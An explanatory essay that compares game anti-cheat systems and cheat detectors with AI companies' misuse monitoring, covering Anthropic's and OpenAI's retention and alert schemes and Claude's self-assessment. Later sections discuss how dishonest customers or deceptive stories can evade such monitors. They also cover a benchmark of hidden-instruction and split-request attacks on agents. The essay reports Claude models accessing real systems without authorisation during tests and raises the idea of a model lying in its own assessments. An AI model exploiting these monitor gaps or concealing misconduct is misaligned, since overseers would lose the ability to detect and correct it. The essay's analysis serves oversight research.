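According to Dorner and Klausner, BattlEye lists the programs running on a computer and the windows open on its screen. It also checks whether the computer is connected to the address of a known cheat seller and looks for everyday applications such as the file compressor 7-Zip. When these scans flag a player, BattlEye's server can send extra scanning code to that player's computer.

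Easy Anti-Cheat builds an identifier for each computer from details such as disk serial numbers, so that a banned player can't return on the same machine. It also sends its maker a record of the drivers in memory, whether or not anyone suspects the player. Dorner and Klausner warn that somebody who obtained these identifiers could track players across game servers or impersonate them.

A company needs much of this information to find cheats, and none of it requires an employee to read a player's letters. But the player has to take the company's word for what the software collects, because disguising the code to stop cheat developers from studying it also stops independent reviewers.

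Riot faced this distrust in April 2020, within days of the start of Valorant's closed test. Players discovered that Vanguard's driver started with Windows and kept running when they weren't playing. Riot defended the design and offered security researchers up to $100,000 for reporting serious flaws. It also added an icon that showed when Vanguard was running and let players turn it off. A player who turns it off has to restart the computer before playing Valorant again.

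That gave players an inconvenient choice. The 2026 change was more substantial because players with suitable computers no longer have to run the driver all day, but Riot took six years to make it.

### When the anti-cheat becomes the weak point

A flawed anti-cheat driver can harm people who have never played the game. In July 2022, a ransomware attacker copied the anti-cheat driver from Genshin Impact, a role-playing game, onto a victim's network and used it to shut down antivirus software. Because the driver had a valid signature, Windows would load it even on computers without the game. The security company Trend Micro described the attack the following month.

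Cheat makers use other companies' flawed drivers to get into the kernel, and in this case a criminal did the same with a game company's driver. Fixing the game doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can keep using an old signed copy of the driver until Windows or a security product blocks it.

Even a driver without a known flaw adds risk. Riot can remotely disable or uninstall Vanguard if somebody discovers a severe vulnerability, but Dorner and Klausner point out that an attacker who hijacked this function could gain access to the kernel. At the time of their study, FACEIT told players to turn off memory integrity, a Windows feature that protects the kernel. Turning it off made players' computers less secure for everything else they did on them.

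Crashes are harder to attribute. Riot extended Vanguard to League of Legends, its most popular game, in May 2024, and some players blamed it for crashes and for computers that would no longer start. Riot answered that fewer than 0.03% of players had reported problems with Vanguard and that it hadn't confirmed any cases of ruined hardware. Even a rate that low could mean up to 3,000 people for every ten million players, though a report doesn't establish what caused the crash.

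### Honest players who can't play

Some people lose access because of the computer they use. On 31 October 2024, Respawn blocked its game Apex Legends on Linux, an operating system that anyone can modify, and on the Steam Deck, a handheld PC that runs Linux. Respawn said that cheats on Linux were harder to detect and becoming more common. It had weighed the effect on honest Linux players against the health of the game for everyone else. Those honest players lost access too, and most of them could not have proved that they weren't cheating.

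Windows users can be shut out too. Easy Anti-Cheat blocks games from running inside a virtual machine, and FACEIT bans players who try it. FACEIT also made players disable the part of Windows that runs virtual machines, which programmers need for some ordinary tools. According to Dorner and Klausner, a game that uses Easy Anti-Cheat won't start while BattlEye's driver is running.

These exclusions differ from mistaken bans because the system is working as intended. The company blocks a type of computer it has decided it can't trust, even if it doesn't suspect the player. Cheaters can also exploit exceptions. When EA let players with faulty motherboards past a security check in Battlefield 6, cheat developers imitated the fault.

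### Why AI companies want to keep conversations

To monitor for misuse, the provider of a hosted model needs access to customers' conversations but not to their computers. For some customers, this is worse than a game's anti-cheat driver, which can see many things on a player's computer unrelated to the game. The AI provider sees only what customers send, but that may include a law firm's privileged documents or a hospital's patient records.

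Many businesses therefore use zero data retention, which means the provider processes a request, returns the answer and stores neither. Misuse classifiers can still check each exchange as it happens, but they can't connect it with one from last week.

In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example of why this matters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. The questions suggest an attack only when they are considered together.

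Anthropic responded to this problem with a rule that took effect on 9 June 2026. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company keeps prompts and answers for 30 days when customers use its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The rule affected organisations that had relied on zero retention, but changed nothing for people on consumer plans, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

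By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

These limits did not help some customers, because their own obligations ruled out any retention. An organisation that kept its old arrangement got an error message when it tried to use Fable 5. The rule also conflicted with the default on Amazon's Bedrock, a service through which businesses use AI models. InfoQ (2026) noted that Anthropic had signalled the rule would not be a one-time exception. In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted that the decision would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success".

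Retaining conversations had the same kinds of drawbacks as anti-cheat. Customers lost privacy, and those who couldn't accept this were shut out of the best models. An intruder could also steal conversations that the provider would otherwise have discarded.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic announced a compromise in September 2026, after working on it with more than 100 customers, including large banks. It opened the system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, to eligible organisations as a public beta on 23 November. Several accounts together show how it works:

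1. The customer's staff or software sends requests to Claude as usual. Automated checks on individual requests still apply.
2. The prompts and answers go into storage in the customer's own cloud account. The customer can encrypt them with its own keys and decide which people have access. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.
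3. An automated system analyses a rolling window of this traffic, meaning a recent stretch that moves forward with time. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists the signals it looks for, which include attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen login details. It can also notice an AI agent that goes beyond what its user wanted.
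4. If the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can collect it or feed it into the software it uses for other security alerts.
5. The team looks up the relevant transcripts, decides what happened and reports back to Anthropic, as Abdullahi (2026) describes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*.

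The main change is who may read a flagged conversation. Under the June rule, an approved Anthropic reviewer could open it. In the new system, only the customer's own people can, not employees of Anthropic or the cloud company.

Software still reads all of it, however. "Zero data retention" now means that the provider stores nothing, though customers might reasonably have thought it meant that nobody compares their requests over time. This arrangement may be enough for a bank, because its rules often concern who can see information and where it is kept. It offers much less to someone who objects to automated surveillance itself.

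Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers must pay the cloud company for storage and, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, staff the queue of alerts. They also lose some features. For example, they can't submit new batches of requests for later processing, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. An organisation that previously had no record of its conversations now has one to protect.

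Letting the customer judge the alerts has some merit. A bank's security team knows whether the bank has hired someone to attack its systems as a test, while an outside reviewer would have to guess. Game companies have no intermediary who both knows the player's circumstances and wants the rules enforced.

Ordinary users don't get this choice. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use these models. OpenAI's zero-retention controls also exclude its consumer plans. This differs from game anti-cheat, where every player gets the same driver, because the AI customers with the most bargaining power get the most privacy.

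### What OpenAI and Amazon can see

OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026, a few weeks before Anthropic's announcement. In the zero-retention version, conversations also stay in storage that the customer controls, and automated systems look for patterns across them. The two systems differ in what the provider learns. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert, but not the text, and can use them to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversations to appeal.

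This lets OpenAI act when a customer keeps quiet, but it has to act on little evidence. An alert marked "severe" and "cyber" could refer to a real attack or a security test. An honest customer can show that it was a test only by handing over the text that the system was meant to keep private.

In its documentation, OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a specific customer, for particular models, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read conversations that its classifiers flag. OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to honest companies, though the warning also helps dishonest ones.

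Amazon has used a third arrangement on Bedrock, in which it does the reviewing itself. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which predates Anthropic's beta, sets out the rules for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Amazon keeps all traffic for up to 30 days and its staff may review what a classifier flags, but it doesn't share the conversations with Anthropic. Amazon exempted customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards until the end of 2026. It can ask a customer to explain a suspected violation and may suspend one who doesn't reply.

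### When the customer is the abuser

All of this works best when the customer is the victim. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, attackers used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks. The company had every reason to want an alert and could have cancelled the key as soon as it got one. The same is usually true when an employee misuses the model or an AI agent exceeds its instructions.

If the customer is the abuser, the alert goes to the person it is about, as if Vanguard sent its findings to the player and asked whether they had cheated. A dishonest customer can dismiss the alert, report no misuse and learn which activity triggered it. Anthropic's announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards did not cover this case. If Anthropic learns of alerts only from the customer, it has little protection against one who lies.

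Still, this recreates only part of the game problem. A cheater controls the machine on which the anti-cheat runs and can attack the detector. An Anthropic customer controls the stored records and the response to alerts, but not the model, the checks on individual requests or the system that analyses the traffic. A request for help with a biological weapon would still go through the same classifier. Detection is weaker for misuse that only a series of requests reveals, which is the kind the system is meant to catch.

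The stored records may be another weak spot, since whoever owns the storage might delete some of them before they are analyzed. A provider could probably detect this by comparing the records with its own count of requests, which it needs for billing anyway. Game companies have no such independent count of what happens on a player's computer.

Much therefore depends on who can use these arrangements. Both Anthropic and OpenAI limit them to eligible organisations, and a large bank is unlikely to be a front for a ransomware gang. It also has a contract and a reputation to lose, whereas a banned cheater may lose only a game account. The harder cases are firms that resell access to thousands of people they barely know, and legitimate companies that decide to copy a model through distillation. A company copying a model may pass every eligibility check, and its own security team would be reviewing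 alerts about a project its managers had approved.

For customers like these, OpenAI's design looks safer because OpenAI learns that something is wrong even if the customer doesn't report it. Anthropic could get much of the same benefit by receiving the category of each alert and setting a deadline for the customer's explanation. It would still have to decide how to respond to a plausible explanation when it can't read the conversation.

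## How well does behaviour reveal cheating or misuse?

AI companies have to judge users by their requests, and game companies can judge players by how they play. Judging by behaviour works fairly well for blatant cases. Two recent detectors for Counter-Strike caught about 60% of the kills or fights in which a player cheated, and wrongly flagged roughly 1% to 3% of the honest ones. Anthropic reports catching a larger share of AI misuse, especially the worst of it. But someone first has to decide which cases really were cheating or misuse, and neither kind of company has a dependable way to do that.

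### How a server-side detector works

The server in a shooter already records each player's position, aim and shots. In Counter-Strike 2, it updates this record 64 times a second, in steps called ticks. The game can save the record as a replay file, so a detector can analyse it after the match.

A long match contains more than a hundred thousand ticks, so developers cut out the few seconds around an important event, such as a shot or a kill. They then convert these clips into features, which are numbers that might distinguish cheaters from everyone else. The change in the direction a player faces since the last tick is more useful than the direction alone, which reveals little. A crude aimbot may swing the view onto an enemy's head and stop abruptly, while a person tends to overshoot and correct. Other features record the weapon, the distance to the target and whether the shot went through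 smoke.

A fight becomes a table with one row of features for each tick, showing how the player's actions changed over time. Developers train a machine-learning model on thousands of these tables, each labelled by whether the player was cheating. Training adjusts the model until its scores fit the labels as closely as possible. The developers then test it on matches they left out of training, and choose the score at which it should flag a player.

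The labels are the hardest part to get right. Developers can take them from another detector's bans, but those cover only the cheats that detector caught. They can ask people to watch replays, but reviewers miss cheating that looks like normal play. Or they can have volunteers play with and without a cheat. Those labels are reliable, but they cover only cheats the developers already have, and a volunteer may not play like somebody who is cheating to win.

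### Player juries and VACnet

Valve used human reviewers for VACnet, the behavioural detector it built for Counter-Strike: Global Offensive. The game already had a review system called Overwatch, in which players watched replays of suspects and voted on whether the suspects had cheated. PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters* describes how the Valve programmer John McDonald connected VACnet to Overwatch in a project that took about a year.

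For each shot, VACnet recorded the weapon, the distance, the result and how the player's view moved from half a second before the shot to a quarter of a second after it. One shot wasn't enough to identify a cheater, so the model took 140 shots from a window of eight rounds and estimated how likely a jury was to convict the player. Valve targeted aimbots first because they act at an easily defined moment, when the player shoots. McDonald said subtle cheats remained hard to detect.

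Suspects reached the jury through player reports or VACnet, and the verdicts became new training data. In 2018, McDonald said that juries convicted 15–30% of the suspects players reported and 80–95% of those VACnet submitted. The rate for its submissions reached 99% for a while when Valve quietly extended VACnet to a two-against-two mode. It could also approach 100% after Valve retrained the model on a new cheat, until cheaters adapted.

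A conviction rate measures precision, if we treat the jury's verdict as the truth, but it doesn't measure recall. A detector that submitted only the ten most blatant aimbot users would have an excellent conviction rate and miss every other cheater. The comparison with player reports is still informative because the same juries judged both groups. VACnet was evidently much better than player reports at identifying players a jury would convict.

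The jury also protected Valve from a feedback problem, because it reviewed cases from player reports as well as those VACnet chose. If VACnet had chosen all the cases, jurors would never have labelled the kinds of cheating it missed, and retraining would not have taught it to find them. According to the abstract of McDonald's conference talk (2018), regular retraining let the network pick up new cheating behaviour within hours, and certain types of cheat had become a hundred times rarer. Valve has not published the data behind that last figure.

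Valve could afford to watch every player, though it was expensive. The game had about 600,000 five-on-five matches a day, and each took around four minutes of processor time to evaluate. That required about 1,700 processors running constantly, and Valve bought twice as many to leave room for growth.

Counter-Strike 2 replaced the older game in 2023. Dust2.in's *VacNet 3.0 rolled out for initial testing* reports that Valve began testing a new version of the detector on a limited set of matches in August 2024. By May 2026, the game was attributing some bans to VACnet instead of showing the usual VAC message, according to Hawk Live's *CS2 updated its anti-cheat and ban system*.

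Player review returned in August 2026, but with less power. *Valve Returns Overwatch to CS2* (Понікарчик, 2026) reports that selected players can again give verdicts, which serve as training data and don't directly affect the suspect. In the new version, called the VACNet Labeling System, reviewers watch suspicious scenes picked out by the system instead of long stretches of a match, according to the Hungarian magazine PCGURU's *Még mindig nem CS:GO a CS2, de már az Overwatchot visszakaptuk* (2026). They answer four questions about each scene, covering aim assistance, seeing through walls, automated jumping and bot-like behaviour.

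The narrower questions should give Valve more useful labels, because a model can learn more from "this player used an aimbot" than from "guilty". Separating the verdict from the punishment also prevents one careless reviewer from getting a player banned. However, if the system chooses every scene, Valve loses the cases from outside the system that player reports used to supply, unless it also includes scenes that its detector classified as innocent.

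There are signs that the current system hurts cheaters. In October 2026, after Valve strengthened its anti-cheat, cheat sellers reportedly advised customers to stay out of Premier, the ranked mode of Counter-Strike 2 (Antipov, 2026, *Читеры в панике*). Sellers are usually reluctant to give such advice because it discourages customers from using their product. In the same month, players described a way to exploit behavioural detection. Cheaters reportedly lured honest opponents into easy kills through smoke, after which the system allegedly banned those opponents (Antipov, 2026, *Читеры нашли способ банить честных игроков в CS2. Античит попал в ловушку*). If the accounts are right, the detector treated a kill through smoke as a sign that the player could see through it, and cheaters learned to get honest players flagged this way.

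### Two detectors with published error rates

Valve doesn't publish VACnet's false-positive rate or recall. Academic detectors are much smaller, but their developers do report such figures.

For *AntiCheatPT*, Loo, Lužkov and Burelli (2025) collected replays of 795 Counter-Strike 2 matches from a website where players share them. The site also shows which players VAC later banned. Of the matches, 317 included at least one banned player and 478 included none.

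The researchers first checked whether the bans were accurate enough to use as labels. In a sample from the matches with a banned player, 92.6% of the banned players had visibly cheated, but only 24.7% of the cheaters had been banned. About three in four cheaters in that sample would therefore have been labelled honest in the training data. So the researchers reviewed all 317 matches by hand. They labelled a player a cheater only if the evidence was beyond reasonable doubt, and labelled uncertain cases honest.

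Their detector assesses one kill at a time, using 44 numbers for each tick from 3.5 seconds before the kill to half a second after it. These describe the attacker, the victim, the weapon, the map and any noise that could have given away the victim's position. A kill through a wall is less suspicious if the victim was running loudly behind it. The model is a tiny transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, and takes about three milliseconds to assess a kill.

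Cheaters made about a fifth of the kills, so the researchers added more altered copies of the cheaters' kills to the training data, with the players' coordinates shifted slightly. The shifts kept the distance between attacker and victim the same and made the model less likely to memorise particular spots on a map. They also kept each match entirely within either the training set or the test set.

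*Server-side Anti-cheat in FPS games for Aimbot detection* (Dhinge, Sukum and colleagues, 2026) describes YAACS, a detector for the older Counter-Strike that classifies fights instead of kills. The best version uses a type of neural network that processes up to 128 ticks, or one second of play, in order while keeping a memory of earlier ticks. Besides aim, its features include grenade use, movement and kill-to-death ratio, because the researchers expected aimbot users to neglect the rest of the game. They compared it with a decision tree, a simpler model that applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a single snapshot.

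| | AntiCheatPT | YAACS, sequence model | YAACS, decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating cases in the test set | 18% | 27% | 24% |
| Accuracy | 89.2% | 88.6% | 96.2% |
| Recall | 63.1% | 60.8% | 92.6% |
| False-positive rate | 3.2% | 0.97% | 2.7% |
| Precision on the test set | 85.1% | 95.9% | 91.5% |

Dhinge and colleagues prefer the sequence model despite its lower accuracy and recall, because a missed cheater may be caught later, while a wrongful ban hurts an honest player immediately. In their tests, the model's false-positive rate fell steadily as the sequences got longer, from 2.26% with 16 ticks to 0.97% with 128. But recall also fell, from about 67% with 32 ticks to 61% with 128, so the longer sequences may partly have made the model flag fewer players overall. Comparing the models' recall at the same false-positive rate would have settled this.

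The paper also suggests running the decision tree, then using the sequence model to remove false accusations. That would probably produce very few false positives, but both models would have to flag a case, so the combined recall could not exceed the sequence model's 61%.

The labels limit how much either result can prove. Dhinge and colleagues do not explain how they knew which players had cheated. Loo and colleagues required evidence beyond reasonable doubt, so their recall applies mainly to cheating that a person can see. They also did not review all the matches without a banned player, and in a sample of those, 2.8% of the "honest" labels were wrong. That is nearly as high as the detector's false-positive rate of 3.2%, so some apparent false positives may have been cheaters nobody had noticed.

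Their figures are also slightly inconsistent. Cheating kills make up 18% of the test set by count, but the reported accuracy and precision fit a share of about 23%. The difference doesn't change the overall conclusion, but it is a reason not to rely on the decimals.

### Why test accuracy says little about live play

Researchers often balance their data so that it includes plenty of cheating. This is sensible for training, but accuracy on a balanced test set can be very misleading because cheating is much rarer in most real matches. Neither test set here was fully balanced, but both probably contained a far higher proportion of cheating than ordinary play does.

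Accuracy can be a misleading measure of cheat detection. In one YAACS experiment, which used sequences of a single tick, all nine versions of the model labelled every case honest. They caught no cheaters but were still 76.7% accurate, because 76.7% of the cases were honest.

Changing the share of cheating has a similar effect on AntiCheatPT. The following calculation keeps its recall and false-positive rate fixed:

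| Share of kills by cheaters | Detector's accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nobody | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80.0% | 50% | 95.1% |
| 20% | 90.1% | 80% | 83.1% |
| 5% | 95.1% | 95% | 50.8% |
| 1% | 96.4% | 99% | 16.5% |

As cheating gets rarer, a detector's accuracy rises, but a larger share of its flags are wrong. When cheaters make 1% of kills, five out of six flags are wrong, and a detector that flagged nothing would be more accurate. YAACS does better because it has fewer false positives, but about 61% of its flags would still be wrong at that rate.

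Loo and colleagues therefore recommend judging a player on several kills, as VACnet did with its 140 shots. Suppose a company acts only if a player gets at least five flags in 20 kills. If AntiCheatPT's mistakes were independent, this rule would catch nearly all cheaters like those in its test set and only about 1 in 2,800 honest players.

In practice, a detector's mistakes aren't independent, because an honest player who has an unusual style or is very good may trigger the same false alarm repeatedly. A cheater can also use an aimbot for only two kills out of 20. Neither study measured error rates per player, which a company would need to know before banning anyone.

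### Chess, where every move has a benchmark

Chess suits this kind of detection much better. Chess programs, called engines, are far stronger than any person, so an analyst can use one to evaluate every legal move in a position and compare the player's choice with the best move. Counter-Strike has no equivalent, because nobody can calculate the best way to enter a room.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, developed the best-known method for detecting cheating from a player's chess moves. Regan and Guy Haworth's *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011) estimates how likely a player of a given strength is to choose each move. Just counting how often a player agrees with the engine would be unfair, because strong players often find the best move and some positions have only one sensible move.

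The central formula is:

probability of a move = (probability of the best move)^E, where E = exp((d/s)^c)

Here d is how much worse the engine rates the move than the best one, measured in pawns and adjusted when one side is far ahead. The values s and c describe the player's skill. A lower s means the player notices smaller differences between moves, and a higher c means the player makes fewer large mistakes. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1.

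For example, suppose there are only two moves and the second is a tenth of a pawn worse. With s at 0.1 and c at 0.5, the player chooses the better move about 67% of the time. A weaker player with s at 0.2 chooses it about 62% of the time. The difference is small for one move but adds up over several games.

The analyst adds up the probabilities of the engine's first choices to get an expected number of matches, then calculates a z-score:

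z = (actual matches − expected matches) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the number of matches normally varies by luck. If a player has a 50% chance of matching the engine in each of 200 positions, the expected number of matches is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7. A player who matches 120 times has a z-score of 2.8, and one who matches 136 times has a z-score of 5.1. Regan leaves out the opening moves, which players often know by heart, and increases the standard deviation somewhat because consecutive moves aren't fully independent. A second test uses the size of the player's mistakes.

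The threshold depends on what other evidence there is. FIDE, the international chess federation, has treated a score of about 2.75 as enough to support physical evidence or observations, such as a phone found on a player. A case that relies on statistics alone needs much more, roughly 4.25 to 5 depending on the event. If the model is right, honest players reach these scores by luck at the following rates:

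| z-score | Chance for an honest player |
|---|---|
| 2.75 | about 1 in 340 |
| 4.25 | about 1 in 94,000 |
| 5 | about 1 in 3.5 million |

About three in every 1,000 honest performances will score above 2.75, so officials want other evidence before they act on such a score.

The method describes how honest people play and measures how far a player departs from that, so unlike VACnet, it doesn't need examples of cheaters. Analysts can also check its false-alarm rate on games from before engines surpassed people, when an engine couldn't have helped a champion.

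The test still depends on knowing the player's strength. A teenager who has improved quickly but played few rated games will match the chess engine's moves more often than the model predicts. A strong player who gets help with only one or two critical moves barely changes the total number of matches. Cheats designed to imitate people create a similar problem in other games.

This method would be difficult to copy for AI misuse. A provider could learn what an ordinary customer's requests look like and might notice a sudden change. But an unusual conversation isn't necessarily harmful, whereas there are very few innocent explanations for a club player suddenly playing like an engine for 200 moves.

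### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

In Anthropic's self-assessment method, Claude judges each conversation after responding, using its general understanding instead of a fixed list of features. Like VACnet, the method does best on the most obvious cases. Measured against a stronger classifier at a 1% false-positive rate, its recall on Claude Fable 5 was 78% overall and 94% for high-priority conversations.

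The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) that Anthropic trained the method in two stages. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, used the safety rules to write example assessments for Claude to learn from. Anthropic trained Claude only on these assessments, not on the conversations before them, so that it would learn to recognise harmful requests without learning to produce harmful answers. In the second stage, Anthropic rewarded Claude for using the right format, identifying the violation and its type, reporting correctly whether it had refused, and giving a priority score close to the stronger model's.

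An assessment adds less than 2% to the computation of running the model, while having a separate model reread the conversation along with the rules can take almost a quarter of a system's computing power. At the same 1% false-positive rate, recall rose from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest. The 96% is higher than Fable 5's 78%, so the two figures presumably come from different sets of conversations.

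The method also worked on types of harm it wasn't trained on. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, recall for the missing type hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. This is an advantage over signatures, and probably over detectors like YAACS, whose features describe one kind of cheat.

The method has found serious misuse. According to 凤凰网, it identified more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US clearing house. In September 2026, it led investigators to a group that was using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. These cases show that the method finds misuse other tools missed, but they can't show how much it fails to detect.

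#### Can a deceived model notice that it was deceived?

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the model is reviewing its own work. If an attacker persuades Claude that a break-in is an authorised security test, the same model then assesses the same conversation, including the attacker's story, and may accept it again. A small separate classifier understands less, but the attacker hasn't spent the conversation persuading it.

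There is some evidence for this concern. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) describes a review of Claude's actions by another AI system. The reviewer flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see Claude's reasoning, which treated the environment as simulated, and about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results. The reviewer was separate from Claude, and no user was trying to misuse Claude, but the same mistaken belief evidently misled both Claude and the reviewer.

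*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* tested an older generation of models and found that they often answered requests they had correctly identified as harmful, up to 30% of the time for Claude 3.7 and more than half the time for Mistral Large. It also found that asking a general model whether a question was harmful worked much better than specialised commercial filters. Asking a model directly about safety can therefore identify harmful requests that the same model would answer.

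Zhang and colleagues describe self-assessment as an additional layer alongside other classifiers, which may still catch an attacker who deceives Claude. Anthropic also runs it in the background instead of using it to block requests. In a test of blocking, attackers still succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 79% without the method, because they could learn from each block what to change. They get no such feedback when the method runs in the background.

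This works well against attackers who need many attempts. It doesn't help much if their first story deceives the model in both its response and its assessment, because they then don't need feedback. It also wouldn't work if a future model deliberately hid its own misconduct, because a model that could lie in its answer could also lie in its assessment.

### The shared problem of labels

VACnet learned to predict what a jury would decide, and Claude learned to predict what a stronger model would decide. In both cases, the company replaced a slow or expensive judge with a cheaper one that it could use on everybody. The replacement tends to miss what the original missed. If jurors can't recognise a subtle aimbot, their verdicts won't train VACnet to detect it, and if Mythos Preview doesn't recognise some kind of harm, Claude will probably miss it as well. Testing the replacement against the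 original won't reveal these errors, because both make them.

An aimbot is cheating in a ranked match whoever uses it, but AI providers have the additional difficulty that the same words can be misuse or honest work depending on who sends them. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check the contractors' conversations that the company had processed without biological-weapons filters. The Next Web reports that Sonnet flagged 1,197 of them as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757, and all but 62 of the rest came from people whose job was to test the model with dangerous requests. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Sonnet may have been right about what nearly every conversation contained, but the content alone didn't show why somebody had written it.

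Game companies can also use scans of players' computers to train or check a behavioural detector. If a scan finds a known cheat, that is strong evidence that doesn't depend on the player's behaviour. AI companies lack this source of labels. Their nearest equivalent is evidence from victims, police or other companies, which usually arrives late and covers few cases.

Researchers can get around the problem by creating the misuse deliberately. For *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 records of AI agents at work, basing the harmful ones on goals known in advance. In one set, the user splits a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests. In another, a harmful instruction is hidden in something the agent reads, such as an email.

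The benchmark also records when each case becomes harmful. In one example, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It later logs in with the stolen passwords, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between messages 25 and 68, because an earlier flag would interrupt work that might still be innocent and a later one would come after the theft.

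Monitors that judged the agent's actions were the best at separating harmful records from harmless ones. Given one of each, chosen at random, they scored the harmful one higher 95% of the time for split-up requests and 99% of the time for hidden instructions. Monitors that judged the content of incoming messages did little better than chance on hidden instructions. All the monitors were poor at flagging split-up requests at the right time.

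Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that such results probably overestimate real safety, because actual attackers can invent methods that aren't in the benchmark. The set of split-up requests also has 582 harmful records and 583 harmless ones, whereas misuse is much rarer in real life. The researchers therefore avoid the F1 score, which depends on the share of harmful cases, and report recall with the false-positive rate held below 10%. That limit is useful for comparing monitors but far too loose for real traffic. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, and a monitor caught every harmful one but also flagged 10% of the rest, only about 1% of the flagged conversations would be harmful.

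The most direct way to find out what a detector misses is to have people review a random sample of the cases it didn't flag. Loo and colleagues did this on a small scale with matches that had no banned players, and a game company could easily do more, because few players mind a stranger watching their replay. Reading random private conversations is much more intrusive, and Anthropic's rules for its stored conversations limit when staff may read them. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a reviewer would also have to read about 10,000 to find one, and then decide whether the person was a criminal or a security tester.

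## What happens when cheats learn to play like people?

A behavioural detector works only if cheating changes how somebody plays. Cheat developers can make that change smaller by having an aimbot move the mouse roughly as a person would. *GAN-Aimbots* (Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki, 2022) tested such a cheat and found that human judges rarely recognised it and an automatic detector made many more mistakes. The cheat also gave players less than half the benefit of a more obvious aimbot. This smaller benefit limits what an expert can gain by cheating, but it matters much less for a weak player who suddenly aims like an expert, or for someone who looks through a wall only when the match depends on it.

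### From snapping to human-like aim

VACnet and similar detectors look for the abrupt movements of a crude aimbot. Cheat developers first tried to hide these movements by adjusting the aimbot by hand. They made it slower, added small random errors, or had it help only when the crosshair was already near an opponent. One public cheat for Counter-Strike: Global Offensive was advertised as "stream-proof", meaning that people watching the cheater play wouldn't notice it.

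Movements that look natural to a viewer can still be easy for a program to recognise. When people move the mouse up or down, each small movement tends to continue the last one. Kanervisto and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between consecutive vertical movements when people played without a cheat, but only 0.04 when they used aimbots that followed hand-written rules. A cheat developer who judged the movements by eye would probably never think to correct the difference.

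Machine learning can copy such patterns without anyone identifying them. The researchers used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network produces mouse movements towards a target and another is trained to distinguish them from recordings of people. Training adjusts the first network to reduce any differences the second detects. The resulting aimbot, trained on less than an hour of recorded play, sometimes overshot its target, as people do, and its vertical movements had a correlation of 0.65.

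### The GAN-Aimbots experiment

The researchers tested the cheat in Doom, a 1993 shooter, with each participant fighting six computer-controlled opponents. They compared it with two ordinary aimbots, a strong one that moved quickly and reacted to opponents in a wide area around the crosshair, and a light one that was slower and covered a smaller area. The participants were lab members, colleagues and people from shooter communities.

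To measure the benefit, 22 people played short games with and without each aimbot. For the detection test, the researchers built a detector like VACnet, which examined mouse movements just before and after each shot. They used games from 23 people for the ordinary aimbots and from eight others for the human-like one. Finally, six judges watched 60 clips, each 30 seconds long. Three had experience reviewing gameplay footage, and three regularly played shooters.

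| | No aimbot | Light | Human-like | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shots that hit | 31.1% | 42.3% | 42.7% | 56.1% |
| Kills per game | 12.1 | 15.7 | 15.5 | 22.0 |
| Detector's error rate | – | 22% | 26–28% | 13% |
| Verdicts of "definitely cheating" | 2% | 52% | 9% | 76% |

The error rate is measured at the setting where the detector misses cheating shots as often as it flags honest ones, so guessing would give 50%. The human-like aimbot has a range of error rates because the researchers made two versions, using recordings of different players.

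The light and human-like aimbots helped players about equally, but the judges were far less likely to be certain about the human-like one. The detector in the table was trained on the same cheat it was tested on. A detector trained only on ordinary aimbots had an error rate of 38–42% on the human-like one, not much better than guessing. Training on one version of the human-like aimbot reduced the error rate on the other version to 30–33%, so a company can benefit from studying a new kind of cheat even if it doesn't have the exact version its players use.

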